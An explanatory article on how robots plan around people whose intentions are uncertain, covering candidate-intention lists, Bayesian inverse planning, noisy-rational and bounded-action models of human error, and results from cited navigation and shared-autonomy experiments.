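# Robot planning around people with several candidate intentions and bounded irrationality

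## What the robot must work out about the person

Robot planning around people is the branch of robotics that studies how a robot should move when a person shares its space or its task. Engineers face this problem on roads, in kitchens and nursing homes, and wherever a person and a robot arm work on the same part. People are harder to predict than a wall or a conveyor belt running at a constant speed, because where a person will be in three seconds depends on what that person wants, which no sensor can measure. The robot also can't assume that the person will take the best route, because people hesitate, misjudge distances and follow habits.

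One way to plan under this double uncertainty is to start with a short list of candidate intentions, which are the goals, tasks or preferences the person might have. For each candidate, the designer supplies a model of how someone with that intention moves, including the mistakes they might make. The robot observes how the person moves, raises the probability of the candidates that fit, and chooses its next move while other candidates are still possible.

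### A person, two shelves and a robot

Suppose a person walks down an aisle towards either shelf A, on the left, or shelf B, on the right. At each step the person moves left, straight or right. A robot has to get past and has no information about which shelf the person wants to reach.

Each move has a cost, a number that measures how badly it serves a given purpose. (Many papers use reward instead, which is cost with the sign reversed.) Each figure below is an extra cost, the difference between a move's cost and that of the best move for the same shelf.

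| Move | Extra cost if the person wants shelf A | Extra cost if the person wants shelf B |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | 2 |
| Straight | 1 | 1 |
| Right | 2 | 0 |

In a real aisle these numbers would change with the person's position, but for simplicity they stay the same here at every step. A straight step has a cost of 1 whichever shelf the person wants, so it is not evidence for either. A left step is the best move for A and the worst for B, so it is evidence for A, but not proof, because someone heading for B may step left to get round a trolley.

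### Why the robot needs a forecast

A robot that reacts only to where the person is now will often react too late. The person may turn into a gap that the robot is already entering, and one of them then has to back out. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) describes an online experiment in which 234 participants solved route puzzles with a robot avatar, trying to visit every target in the least time. One version of the robot kept to its initial joint plan. Another recomputed the plan each time the person reached a target, and those teams finished significantly faster. A third version estimated the person's next target from their movement so far, so that it could replan before they arrived.

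In one condition of the hallway experiment in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026), a wheeled robot uses the person's path to predict which side they will probably pass on, then takes the other side. It has to predict this because it must choose a side before the two meet.

### Two simple answers that fail

A robot that treats the person's likeliest intention as certain can end up in their way. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the person in the aisle is going to shelf A and a 40% chance that they are going to shelf B, on the right. The robot plans for shelf A and heads for the right-hand side. If these probabilities are accurate, the person will be going there too four times in ten.

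*Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) simulated a car approaching someone crossing the road who could be a pedestrian or a Segway rider, two types that can move at very different speeds. Over 1,000 randomised trials, a planner that assumed the more likely type was correct failed 11% of the time and took 4.49 seconds on average, while one that always guarded against both types never failed but took 6.27 seconds.

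A robot that guards against everything a person might do can get stuck when there are many possibilities. In the aisle, a person who may go left, straight or right at every step could be almost anywhere across its width after a few steps, so no gap is safe and the robot waits. Hu and colleagues ran a larger version of the road crossing with nine possible destinations for the person. The simulated person headed for one of them with some random disturbance. The guard-against-everything planner left 54.5% of runs unfinished, counting both failures and runs that hit the ten-second limit. It failed outright in 5.2% of runs because the team could compute only an approximate solution for a problem of that size. The planner that trusted its best guess failed in 10.3%.

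A third planner did far better on both counts. It guarded only against types that were still reasonably likely given its observations, and it took into account what it would learn later. In the small test it never failed and took 4.73 seconds; in the large one it left 0.7% of runs unfinished. These results come from its inventors' own tests on simulated people. When the simulated person acted in ways the planner had ruled out as too unlikely, its failure rate in the small test rose from zero to 3.3%. Still, the results are good evidence that a robot can avoid being reckless without standing still.

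Roboticists call the stationary outcome the freezing robot problem. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) describes a planner that classifies every forward path as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes needless evasive manoeuvres even though a usable path usually exists. These manoeuvres can be worse than stopping; in one run in a university dining hall, the robot hit a wall while making way for people.

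Trautman shows that better forecasts alone do not prevent freezing, which can happen even when the planner has every person's exact path in advance. If people walk towards the robot shoulder to shoulder, a planner that treats their paths as fixed has to go round the whole group, even if they would have made room. Over 488 runs in a dining hall, his noncooperative planner behaved unsafely more than three times as often as one that modelled both the several goals each person might have and people's readiness to make room.

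The dissertation *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) still lists worst-case planning as a known cause of freezing in dense crowds. It also notes that planners that rely on prediction face the opposite danger, because a person who behaves in a way the model did not allow for can invalidate the limits that were supposed to prevent a collision.

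### Which intention, and how imperfectly pursued

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) begins with a woman who is walking down a street, pauses, turns and runs the other way. She may be moving erratically towards the place she always meant to reach, she may have changed her mind, or she may have finished an errand that the onlooker did not notice and be rushing to the next one. In the first case she is pursuing the same intention badly, while in the other two her intention has changed.

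The person's movement looks the same in all three cases, so the robot has to estimate intention and rationality together. A single step to the left in the aisle makes shelf A almost certain if the robot's model assumes that people nearly always take the best step, but the same step is very weak evidence if the model assumes that people wander a good deal. Designers often represent this assumption with a single number, the rationality coefficient β, which sets how strongly the person favours better actions. When β is zero, the person chooses at random.

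Dragan, in *An Optimization-Centric Theory of Mind for Human-Robot Interaction*, proposes that the robot infer β along with the intention instead of having the designer set it by hand. She also warns in her slides that when the person looks too far from sensible under the model, that is a reason to doubt the model. For example, if a robot has only two shelves on its list of intentions, someone who walks straight through the aisle to the exit will look like a clumsy shopper, when in fact they have an intention that isn't on the list. Any finite list leaves some intentions out. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) acknowledges that its method considers only finite sets of goals, while the number of goals people pursue is easily infinite.

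### The loop, and the words for its parts

The state is everything about the situation that matters for what happens next, such as positions and speeds. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The robot also models the person as having a policy for each intention, which gives a probability to each of the person's moves. The belief is the set of probabilities the robot currently gives to the candidate intentions and to any other hidden trait it tracks. In the aisle, a robot with no evidence either way might start with a belief of 0.5 for A and 0.5 for B.

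The robot then repeats four steps several times a second or faster:

1. It observes. The person steps left.
2. It updates the belief. A left step is cheap for A and expensive for B, so A gains probability at B's expense.
3. It forecasts. It works out where a person bound for A would go next, does the same for B, and averages the two with the belief as weights. The result is an occupancy forecast: the probability that the person will be at each place at each future moment.
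4. It acts. It makes one short movement that looks good under that forecast, and starts again.

*Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) reports this loop running on a real robot that patrolled an area among several people. In one configuration, the list held eight candidate goals. When a person left a goal, the software reset its belief about that person to equal probabilities, because the earlier evidence was about a trip the person had finished. The robot averaged 0.7 metres per second around people. It still moved too cautiously at first when several people were near, despite the fast loop and a sensible list of goals.

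Averaging over the belief and then acting is a shortcut, because it ignores what the robot will learn later. The full problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the actions taken in it, and "partially observable" means that part of the state is hidden. *Guided Exploration of Human Intentions for Human-Robot Interaction* (Chen, Hsu and Lee, 2018) models a lane change this way. The robot can observe the positions and speeds of both cars, but not whether the other driver is aggressive or conservative, which the paper assumes stays fixed during the encounter.

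A solution to a POMDP is a policy that takes the belief as an input along with the visible state. Such a policy can choose actions partly for what the robot will learn from them. In the lane change, a robot car that waits learns nothing, because the other driver holds speed. If the car starts to move over, the driver either yields or accelerates, and the car becomes more certain about the driver. Exact solutions are infeasible to compute for most realistic problems, so practical planners approximate them.

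### Inverse planning

The second step of the loop comes from psychology. Planning runs from a goal to actions: given where I want to go, which steps are sensible? Baker and colleagues run it backwards, and ask which goal would make the observed steps sensible. They call this inverse planning, and write it with Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions, surroundings) ∝ P(actions | goal, surroundings) × P(goal | surroundings)

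The last factor is how likely the goal was before anyone moved. The factor before it is how well that goal explains the movement, assuming people mostly, but not always, take the more efficient steps. The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", so the results for all the goals are scaled to sum to one.

To test whether people reason like this when watching someone move, the team showed 16 participants short animations of a dot moving through a maze with three marked goals. Each animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. Some mazes had a wall with a gap in it. When the dot went round the wall instead of through the gap, participants gave a lower rating to the goal that the gap would have helped it reach most. The formula predicts this, because anyone heading for that goal would have taken the short cut.

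A version of the model in which the dot could occasionally change its goal matched people's ratings with a correlation of 0.97. The version with a single fixed goal reached 0.82, because it could explain detours only as noise. A crude rule based only on the last move reached 0.96, so most of the animations did little to separate the theories, although the gap mazes did. In a second experiment, participants judged which goal the dot had been pursuing earlier on its path. The correlation was 0.95 for the changing-goal version and 0.57 for the fixed-goal version.

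These numbers are limited as evidence for robotics because the experimenters drew the paths themselves. The ratings are evidence about how people interpret movement, but they don't establish whether people in a real aisle move the way the formula assumes.

Roboticists adopted the idea from psychologists, who wanted to know the person's goal, but a robot mostly uses the goal to predict the person's next few steps. Trautman describes an early example in which Ziebart and colleagues learned from a large record of walked paths how pedestrians in an office choose their routes. Their robot then took the routes that would least disturb the paths it expected people to follow. By the time of Dragan's 2017 survey of her group's work, the robot updated its belief while the person was still moving, still assuming that people are more likely to choose more efficient courses of action.

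### What "bounded irrationality" means

"Bounded irrationality" is related to Herbert Simon's "bounded rationality". *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) summarises Simon as saying that people often lack the time and mental capacity for perfectly rational decisions. Some robotics work models the cause of these shortcomings directly, usually as limited memory, with the person reacting only to the last few things that happened. When Chen and colleagues fitted such a model to ten people in a driving simulator, looking back more than two steps did not further improve its predictions.

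Bounded irrationality here means that the robot assumes a limit on how far a person pursuing a given intention may depart from the best action for it. The limit applies whatever the cause of the departure, such as haste, habit, a dropped glove, or a wrong idea of what the robot is about to do.

The limit comes in two forms, one of which uses probabilities. In the noisy-rational model, also called the Boltzmann model, better actions are exponentially more likely but every action remains possible, so a shopper who wants shelf A still steps to the right on rare occasions. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) suggests a richer variant for its simulated humans that mixes habitual behaviour with noisy-rational choice. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that a robot inferred people's preferences significantly better when its model had the right kind of irrationality, even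 approximately, than when it treated all irrationality as noise.

The other form is a bounded action set, which lists what the person can do and rules out everything else. Hu and colleagues gave their pedestrian a top speed of 2 metres per second in either direction along one axis, and their Segway rider up to 8 metres per second in one direction only. For the aisle, a designer might allow any move whose extra cost is at most 1. A person who wants A may then go left or straight, so the robot rules out A after a single step to the right, which is a mistake if the person was only avoiding a trolley. Raising the limit to 2 prevents that mistake but allows all three moves for both shelves, so the robot must again guard against every move.

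## Choosing the candidate intentions

Updating the robot's belief only shifts probability among the intentions on its list, so watching a person for longer can't make up for a missing intention. But a longer list takes more work to build and gives the robot more possible futures to guard against.

### What a candidate can be

The simplest candidate intention is to reach a particular place. The robot needs the place's coordinates and a way to judge which moves lead there. For the two shelves, the table of extra costs provides that. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler rule, in which the sensible move is one step along the straight line to the target. In shared autonomy, a person steers a robot, in this case an arm controlled with a joystick, while the robot works out the target and helps. This rule works above a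 clear table, but in a building the robot also needs a map, since someone heading for a room behind a wall will first walk to the door.

When a candidate intention is to grasp an object, the goal's location can change, so the robot must be able to detect the object and notice when someone moves it.

A task goal, such as getting ready for a hike, has no single location. *Two ways to make your robot proactive* (Buyukgoz, Grosinger and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a set of facts that must all be true. For the hike, the person must have collected the backpack, compass and water bottle, and must be outside. The robot also needs a list of possible actions, with each action's requirements and effects, so that planning software can work out which actions remain to reach the goal.

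A reward function is the most general kind of candidate. It is usually a weighted sum of a few features, such as speed and distance from other cars, and each candidate is a different set of weights. The robot must have the right features beforehand. If none of them measures how wet the floor is, no set of weights will describe a person walking around a puddle.

A manoeuvre is a way of carrying out an intention, and the robot may already know the intention. In *Multimodal Probabilistic Model-Based Planning for Human-Robot Interaction* (Schmerling, Leung and colleagues, 2017), two cars must swap lanes on a short stretch of motorway. Both drivers signal, so each knows what the other wants, but not who will pass in front. Here the robot needs to know how each manoeuvre would unfold over the next second or two.

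A candidate can also be a type of person, such as the pedestrian and the Segway rider in the road-crossing tests. The robot then needs the speed limits of each type. The robot can treat a person's type as an intention, though it isn't one in the everyday sense, because it is hidden and affects how the person moves. Types can also be combined with goals, so two shelves and two types of person make four candidates.

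### Lists from designers, cameras and recordings

Buyukgoz and colleagues gave a simulated household robot a handwritten list of four goals a person might have: hiking, walking the dog, watching television and reading a book. Whenever the situation changes, the robot computes the shortest plan from there to each goal and picks the goal with the fewest actions left. If two goals tie, it picks neither.

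Each of the four goals takes four actions from the start. When the person picks up the backpack, hiking needs three more actions and the other goals still need four, so the robot concludes after one action that the goal is hiking. If the person fetches the tea instead, television and reading both need three more actions, and the robot draws no conclusion.

Anyone can follow and check this reasoning. But it assumes the person is rational, as Buyukgoz and colleagues acknowledge, and the robot will mistake someone who is only moving the backpack off a chair for a hiker. The rule also favours short tasks. If one goal needed only three actions from the start, the robot would pick it before the person had done anything.

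A fixed list of objects goes out of date when the objects move, so Belsare and colleagues built their list using a camera on the robot's wrist. An object detector counts the objects in view, a clustering algorithm divides the three-dimensional image into that many groups, and the centre of each group becomes a candidate. The system ignores the detector's labels but depends on a correct count.

Eighteen people tried plain joystick control, this system with its camera-built list, and a version with a list supplied in advance. When the supplied list was perfect, completion times with the camera-built list were within 10.5% of those with the supplied one. In another task, the supplied list contained two objects standing in front of the target but not the target itself. Participants did significantly worse with that list than with no assistance, and none preferred that version.

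This happened because the robot scored its candidates with a weight of 0.7 on how close the arm was to an object and only 0.3 on whether the joystick command pointed there. The arm had to pass between the two listed objects to reach the target, so it was always near a wrong one, and the robot pulled towards each in turn. Belsare and colleagues say people could overcome this pull because the robot's share of control was limited to 80%. The camera-built list avoided the problem because the target was in view. However, that list covers only what a camera can see, and the team still had to tell the robot where objects could be put down.

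Some intentions are hard to write down and don't correspond to anything a camera could pick out. In 2017, Schmerling and colleagues learned them from 1,105 lane swaps between pairs of people in a driving simulator. They trained a neural network to produce a mixture whose components represent different ways the other driver might behave over the next 1.5 seconds. The network takes in the encounter so far and the robot's planned moves, so its forecast changes if the robot starts to yield. The robot car sampled nearly 100,000 possible futures for the other driver every 0.3 seconds to score its options.

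With this method, nobody has to define the manoeuvres in advance, but Schmerling and colleagues acknowledge that it needs much more data than a model built from first principles. An assessor can inspect the futures that the network produces, but has no written list to check for gaps. *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) gives another reason for caution. Recorded traffic contains few dangerous encounters, so a model that learns from it may lack the behaviours that matter most for safety. Chen, Huang and Chen built their own pedestrian model by hand.

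### Candidates from vision-language models

A vision-language model takes images and text and produces text. Its output can include a goal that no designer listed, which makes it an attractive source of candidate intentions for robots in homes, where people's possible goals are so varied.

*HINT-Plan* (Liu, Palmieri and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that inferred a person's goal in a household simulator. The model received a series of images from a fixed camera, a structured description of the rooms and objects, and the robot's own instructions. It returned one goal for the person, written as conditions that should become true. Planning software then produced a joint plan that achieved both the person's goal and the robot's without the person and robot needing the same object at the same time. The 2,400 trials covered six activities, four homes and two robot tasks.

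The best model tested, GPT-5.6-Sol, identified the person's whole goal in 63.54% of trials, and 69.71% of the joint plans succeeded. Plans succeeded 97.90% of the time when the model had identified the goal correctly and 20.57% of the time when it had not. Success also depended heavily on the activity. It was 99.13% when only the last action remained unseen, as when someone has switched on the television and is about to sit down, but 25.50% when the person had to move two items and the images covered only the first.

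A list of candidate intentions would help with those two-item activities, because someone who has put one shirt away may go back for a second shirt or for a book, and the images can't show which. HINT-Plan still picks one intention, so it has the same weakness as a robot that treats the most likely shelf as certain. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they do not model uncertainty about the intention. Their simulated person also doesn't act independently, because the planning software chooses the person's remaining actions along with the robot's. A success means that a workable joint plan exists, but a real person might not follow it.

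In *HEIR* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 17 participants wearing eye-tracking glasses made 1,836 spoken requests over 300 sessions in staged home settings. An operator remotely controlled the robot that carried out the requests. The team then tested how well a vision-language model, Gemma-4-31B, could work out each request from different inputs.

| What the model received | Object locations correct | Sequence of steps exactly right |
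|---|---|---|
| The words of the request | 20.47% | 30.27% |
| Words and the robot's camera | 54.86% | 63.51% |
| Words, robot's camera and the person's own view | 71.13% | 72.43% |
| All of these and the person's gaze | 77.69% | 78.11% |

Marking the centre of the person's view instead of their measured gaze gave 71.39% for locations, so most of the last gain came from knowing where they were looking. Adding the model's own interpretations of earlier requests in the session helped a little more. But a robot in a shop will rarely have access to a customer's glasses. Without them, the model put objects in the wrong place almost half the time, even though the person had just asked aloud for them.

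On a real robot, the full system completed 5 of 27 requests (18.52%). Zhang and colleagues attribute the low figure largely to errors that build up across perception, planning and movement, so it does not measure intention recognition alone.

Neither project compared its model with a hand-written list. In the closest test, Liu and colleagues supplied the person's true goal, and success rose to 96.38%. A hand-written list could do about that well if it contained the goal and the robot always identified it, which is a generous assumption. For a small and stable set of goals, a hand-written list still seems better, because people can check every entry and the robot can use it instantly. GPT-5.6-Sol took a median of 6.42 seconds to answer, and someone walking at 1.2 metres per second covers nearly 8 metres in that time. A model that slow can suggest candidates in the background, but a faster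 method has to update the robot's belief about them.

### How finely to divide the list

"Shelf A" could be one candidate, or each product on it could be a separate candidate. A robot that fetches the product needs the separate candidates, but one that only has to get past the person doesn't, since it will keep right whichever product the person is after.

Two candidate intentions can share an entry if they predict the same movement and require the same robot action throughout the encounter. If they require the same action but predict different movements, the robot can treat them as one when it plans, but should keep them separate when it updates the belief. If it merges them in the update, it has to explain two different paths with a single, less precise model.

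Splitting candidate intentions into finer ones also changes the starting probabilities if the designer gives every candidate equal probability. Suppose shelf A holds three products and shelf B holds one. If the candidates are the two shelves, A starts at 50%. If they are the four products, A starts at 75%, although the robot has learned nothing new about the person. The designer can avoid this by assigning each shelf a probability first and then dividing it among the shelf's products.

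Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, automate much of this for a joystick-controlled arm. They call a language model many times in parallel, and each call proposes a goal in the form of an action and an object, such as opening the oven. The software merges proposals that mean the same thing. It then decides whether it has seen enough by estimating the coverage, which is the chance that another proposal would match one it already has:

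coverage = 1 − (goals proposed exactly once ÷ total proposals)

If three goals have come up only once in 20 proposals, estimated coverage is 0.85 and the software collects more proposals. If only one has, coverage is 0.95 and the software stops. The list is therefore longer when more goals are plausible. The estimate covers only what the language model tends to propose, so it can reach 0.95 even if the model never proposes the goal the person has.

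The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of people. If each of *k* people has *n* possible goals, there are *n* to the power *k* combinations. Three people choosing between two shelves have 8, and five people who each have the eight goals on the patrolling robot's list have 32,768. Keeping a separate belief for each of the five people requires only 40 probabilities, but the robot then can't represent that a couple will probably go to the same shelf, or that one person will wait for another. A reasonable compromise is to consider combinations only for people close enough to affect each other.

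### Starting probabilities

Equal probabilities are a fair default when there is no information about which intentions are more likely. If a shop has counted how many customers go to each shelf, its robot should use those counts. Fu and colleagues use the number of times the language model proposed each goal. This is convenient, but it measures how likely the model is to propose a goal rather than how often people in that kitchen pursue it.

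Zero is a dangerous starting value, because Bayes' rule works by multiplication and no amount of evidence can raise a probability of zero.

The starting value can matter a great deal, as in Chen and colleagues' 2026 simulations of a car approaching a large obstacle, such as a bus, that may hide a pedestrian. When the car started with a belief of 0 that there was a pedestrian, it collided in 75.0% of 600 runs. At 0.2 it collided in 29.3%, at 0.4 in 12.0% and at 0.8 in 5.3%. The average time for a successful pass rose from 6.4 to 8.7 seconds. All five simulated behaviours involved a pedestrian entering the road, so these tests favour a high starting belief and don't measure how much time the car would waste at buses with nobody behind them.

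### Room for an unlisted intention

A catch-all candidate represents any intention that isn't on the list. Its model of movement is close to random, so it gives every action a low but nonzero probability.

Suppose that someone who wants shelf A steps left 66.5% of the time, straight 24.5% and right 9%, with left and right swapped for shelf B, while the catch-all assigns each move a probability of one third. The robot starts with 45% on each shelf and 10% on the catch-all. A left step lowers the catch-all's probability because it is twice as likely under A, while a straight step raises it because going straight is less likely under either shelf. The catch-all reaches 34% after five straight steps and 71% after ten, which is sensible if the person is walking through to the exit.

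However, the catch-all spreads out the forecast. If the robot puts all its probability on A, it gives three steps to the right in a row a probability of 0.07%. With 90% on A and 10% on the catch-all, this rises to 0.44%, about six times as high. A planner with a strict limit on collision risk may wait or take a wider path, even when the person is going to shelf A. Giving the catch-all a smaller share makes the robot less cautious, but also slower to detect that its list is wrong.

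Some shared-autonomy systems use a cut-off instead. In *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021), the robot takes commands that look too poor for every intention it knows as a sign that an intention is missing. It then stops helping with the wrong intention and learns the new one from what the person does. In *Learning to Share Autonomy Across Repeated Interaction* (2021), a simulated robot that had learned only to open a drawer gave control back when the person reached for a can, and the new task took no more effort than without assistance.

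The 2026 system by Fu and colleagues leaves the person in full control when the joystick command points more than 90 degrees away from what every candidate intention calls for. This test is too lenient to detect a person who is walking straight down the aisle to the exit, because they are also moving partly towards both shelves while the shelves are still ahead. A mobile robot also has no control to give back, so the best it can do is slow down, stop or ask the person.

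Hypothesis injection makes the robot plan for rare, dangerous behaviour without raising its estimate of how likely that behaviour is. Chen and colleagues' car represents its belief as a collection of weighted guesses about the pedestrian. Before planning, the software makes a temporary copy of this collection and changes a fraction of the guesses so that in them the pedestrian suddenly surges forward, turns back or freezes. The car uses the altered copy to choose its action, then discards the copy and keeps the original belief.

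| Fraction of guesses altered | Runs with a collision | Average time for a successful pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5% | 7.97 s |
| 0.1 | 7.7% | 8.02 s |
| 0.3 | 5.3% | 8.65 s |
| 0.8 | 2.3% | 9.15 s |

Cutting collisions by about three quarters seems worth an extra 1.2 seconds. However, the behaviours the designers imagined closely resemble those in the test, where simulated pedestrians accelerated, turned back or stopped in the road. The result is weaker evidence about behaviour the designers did not imagine. In successful runs, the average shortest time to a possible collision also fell from 1.74 seconds at the lowest setting to 0.96 seconds at the highest, perhaps because these runs now included closer encounters that would otherwise have ended in a crash.

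Injection also keeps the car cautious for longer than a catch-all does. A catch-all loses probability as the person behaves predictably, but Chen and colleagues alter the same fraction of guesses every time the car plans. The fraction is best understood as a setting for how defensively the car drives, since 80% is not a realistic estimate of how many pedestrians behave abnormally.

The robot can also generate new candidates while the person is acting. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) proposes that people do this when they guess each other's goals and there are too many possibilities to list. The observer quickly thinks of a few plausible goals, then uses inverse planning to discard those that don't fit the actions so far. Fu and colleagues' robot works similarly. The language model keeps proposing new sets of goals, taking account of those the person has completed or rejected, and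 the robot uses the person's joystick commands to choose between them.

Of the 12 people who used the system in the study, 11 preferred it to plain joystick control and two other kinds of assistance. Success rates and completion times were similar to those with the plain joystick, but people spent less time steering. The robot didn't help until one goal's probability passed 80%, and even then its share of the control was only 10%, so that the person could always override a bad guess. On an unfamiliar task, the person had to steer throughout the first attempt.

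Each new set of candidates also starts with weights from the language model's proposals, so movements the robot saw earlier count only if the software scores them against the new goals. Until a suitable candidate is added and some evidence supports it, the robot still needs a catch-all, a cut-off or a wide margin to keep it from acting confidently on the old list.

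## Modelling how people depart from the best action

The robot also needs a model of how imperfectly the person might pursue each candidate intention. The choice of model affects how much the robot learns from each step and how much distance it has to keep from the person.

### The noisy-rational formula

The value of an action under an intention measures how well the action serves that intention, including whatever the person will still have to do afterwards. In the aisle it is the extra cost with a minus sign in front. For someone who wants shelf A, a left step has a value of 0, a straight step −1 and a right step −2. The noisy-rational model turns these values into probabilities:

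P(action | intention) ∝ exp(β × value of the action under that intention)

With β = 2, the left step gets a weight of exp(0) = 1, the straight step exp(−2) = 0.135 and the right step exp(−4) = 0.018. Dividing each weight by the total, 1.154, gives the bottom row of this table.

| β | Left | Straight | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
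| 2 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |

For shelf B, left and right swap places. Each extra unit of cost divides an action's probability by 7.4 when β is 2, but only by about 1.65 when β is 0.5.

In a real building the designer has to calculate the values. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018) sets the value of a step towards a goal to minus the sum of the step's length and the straight-line distance that remains after it. If the person is 5 metres from the shelf, a one-metre step towards it has a value of −1 − 4 = −5, a one-metre step sideways about −6.1, and a one-metre step backwards −7. These values fall short of the best by 0, 1.1 and 2, much like those in the aisle. Standing still also has a value of −5, so this formula makes a pause as likely as a step forward unless the designer adds a penalty for time.

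β has no meaning apart from the units of cost. If the designer measured the same steps in centimetres, the extra costs would be 0, 110 and 200, and β = 2 would describe someone who practically never errs. It would take a β of 0.02 to get the original probabilities back. A β copied from another robot is useless without the cost function that came with it.

*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning* treats β as a measure of how well the robot's model explains the person's movement, and *SHARP* (2021) gives "model confidence" as another name for it. This seems a better reading than the trait of the person that "rationality coefficient" suggests, since someone heading for an exit that isn't among the robot's candidate goals gets a low β however sensibly they walk. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) warns that if the robot keeps β high while assuming the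 wrong goal for the person, its predictions will be confident and mistaken.

### Ruling actions out

A bounded action set needs no probabilities, only a rule for which actions to allow under each intention.

One way to build the set is to draw a box around the best action, for example by including every speed within half a metre per second of the expected speed and every heading within 30 degrees of the expected heading. The box can also depend on the type of person. Hu and colleagues used different boxes for the pedestrian and the Segway rider in their road-crossing tests.

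Another way to build the set is to keep every action whose probability under the noisy-rational model is above a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 5% and β = 2, the set for shelf A contains left and straight. With β = 0.5, it contains all three moves, because even a right step has a probability of 18.6%. An inaccurate β can therefore produce the wrong set.

*Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding* (2021) assumes much less about ordinary behaviour. The robot doesn't know what the person wants or everything they can do. The designer assumes only that the person always allows for some cautious move by the robot, such as braking, and that they will choose from a known set of actions when they can't guarantee their own safety.

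### Rare errors and impossible ones

The more steps a person takes, the more it matters whether a model treats an error as rare or impossible. Suppose a robot assumes that someone who wants shelf A will only go left or straight, while the person actually follows the noisy-rational model with β = 2. The chance of going right is only 1.6% at each step, but the chance of doing so at least once in ten steps is 14.8%, so the robot's assumption would fail for about one shopper in seven.

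The two models therefore support different safety claims. With the noisy-rational model, a designer can claim that the probability of a collision is at most a certain value, provided people make errors as often as the model predicts. A designer who uses a bounded set can claim that no collision will happen as long as the person stays inside the set.

The claim about probability is hard to support when the probability is very small. Cheng, Murray and Burdick (2021), in *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty*, point out that a car with a 1-in-1,000 chance of a safety violation every ten seconds would commit one about every three hours. They argue that the chance should be below 1 in 100 million.

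They used drone recordings of drivers on German motorways to test whether models of human behaviour could support such a figure. They fitted a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to how far drivers strayed from the expected path. They made the test easy by giving the model each driver's target lane and training it on situations very similar to those in the test. Even so, the model was highly inaccurate for deviations predicted to occur less than 1% of the time, and combining up to four bell curves didn't help.

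With the values Cheng and colleagues used, the noisy-rational model reduces to the same bell curve and so makes the same errors. A designer could choose values that give rare errors a different probability, but would still need a huge amount of data to check it. Widening the forecast enough to be safe also has a drawback. When the team drew a region meant to contain all but about one in 10 million of a car's possible paths, the region spread into the neighbouring lanes.

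A bounded set avoids the need to estimate tiny probabilities, but the designer must justify its boundary. For example, a shopper who jumps back from a falling box may act outside the set.

### Mistakes that follow a pattern

The main objection to the noisy-rational model is that it treats human errors as random when many of them are systematic. Suppose most people who want shelf A walk straight until they are level with it and then turn. The formula never gives a worse action a higher probability than the best one, so a straight step can't get a probability above one third, whatever the value of β. A robot using this model would therefore predict typical shoppers poorly.

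Risk is one reason people depart from the best action. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) asked people to stack cups with a robot arm. A stable tower always earned 20 points, while an unstable one earned 105 points but collapsed 80% of the time, averaging 21. A noisy-rational person would choose the unstable tower at least half the time. The Stanford AI Lab reports that in preliminary studies, people chose the stable one 84% of the time.

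Kwon and colleagues kept the exponential formula but took the values from prospect theory, which describes how people judge gambles. In this theory, a gain of R points feels like R to the power α, with α between 0 and 1, so each additional point matters less. Losses have their own exponent and a multiplier that can make them weigh more than gains. People also misjudge probabilities, so that a chance p of a gain feels like

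w(p) = p^γ ÷ (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

With γ = 0.6, a person treats a 5% chance as if it were 13%. Even without this distortion, α can reverse the choice of tower. With α = 0.5, the stable tower is worth √20 = 4.5 and the unstable one 0.2 × √105 = 2.0, so the stable tower has the higher value.

In an online survey, 30 people imagined driving towards a yellow light and chose whether to stop or accelerate. When the light had a 5% chance of turning red, accelerating was the better bet, but most people still stopped. Kwon and colleagues scored each model by the logarithm of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its predicted choice frequencies and the real ones, so a lower score means a closer match. The prospect-theory model scored −5.7 and the noisy-rational model −3.3. This advantage came from the 5% case, as the two models did about equally well when the light had a 95% chance of turning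 red and stopping was the right choice.

For the towers, the scores from 50 people online were −8.7 and −1.3. But the team scored both models on the same choices it had used to fit them, which favours the model with more adjustable parameters. A lab test with ten people is more convincing, though small. The participants finished sooner with the robot that used prospect theory, and its arm travelled less because it got in their way less often.

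The robot had to be given the points and the collapse rate in advance, and these tests involved single choices rather than a whole walk. The bias may also matter only when the options are close in value. When one option in the driving survey was far better than the other, people chose it 93% of the time.

People can also confuse their goals or fail to plan ahead. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, model these mistakes separately from accidental actions. In their model, a person has a small chance at each step of confusing the goal with a similar one, such as trying to spell "paer" instead of "pear". The person plans only a limited number of steps ahead, so they can run into unforeseen trouble. Occasionally they do something they didn't intend, such as dropping a block.

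One puzzle has gems behind locked doors, and each key works only once. In one animation, a player who wants the red gem wastes a key and can no longer reach that gem. Viewers recognised that the player wanted the red gem as soon as the first door opened. The noisy-rational model instead shifted probability to the yellow gem, because it was the only one the player could still reach.

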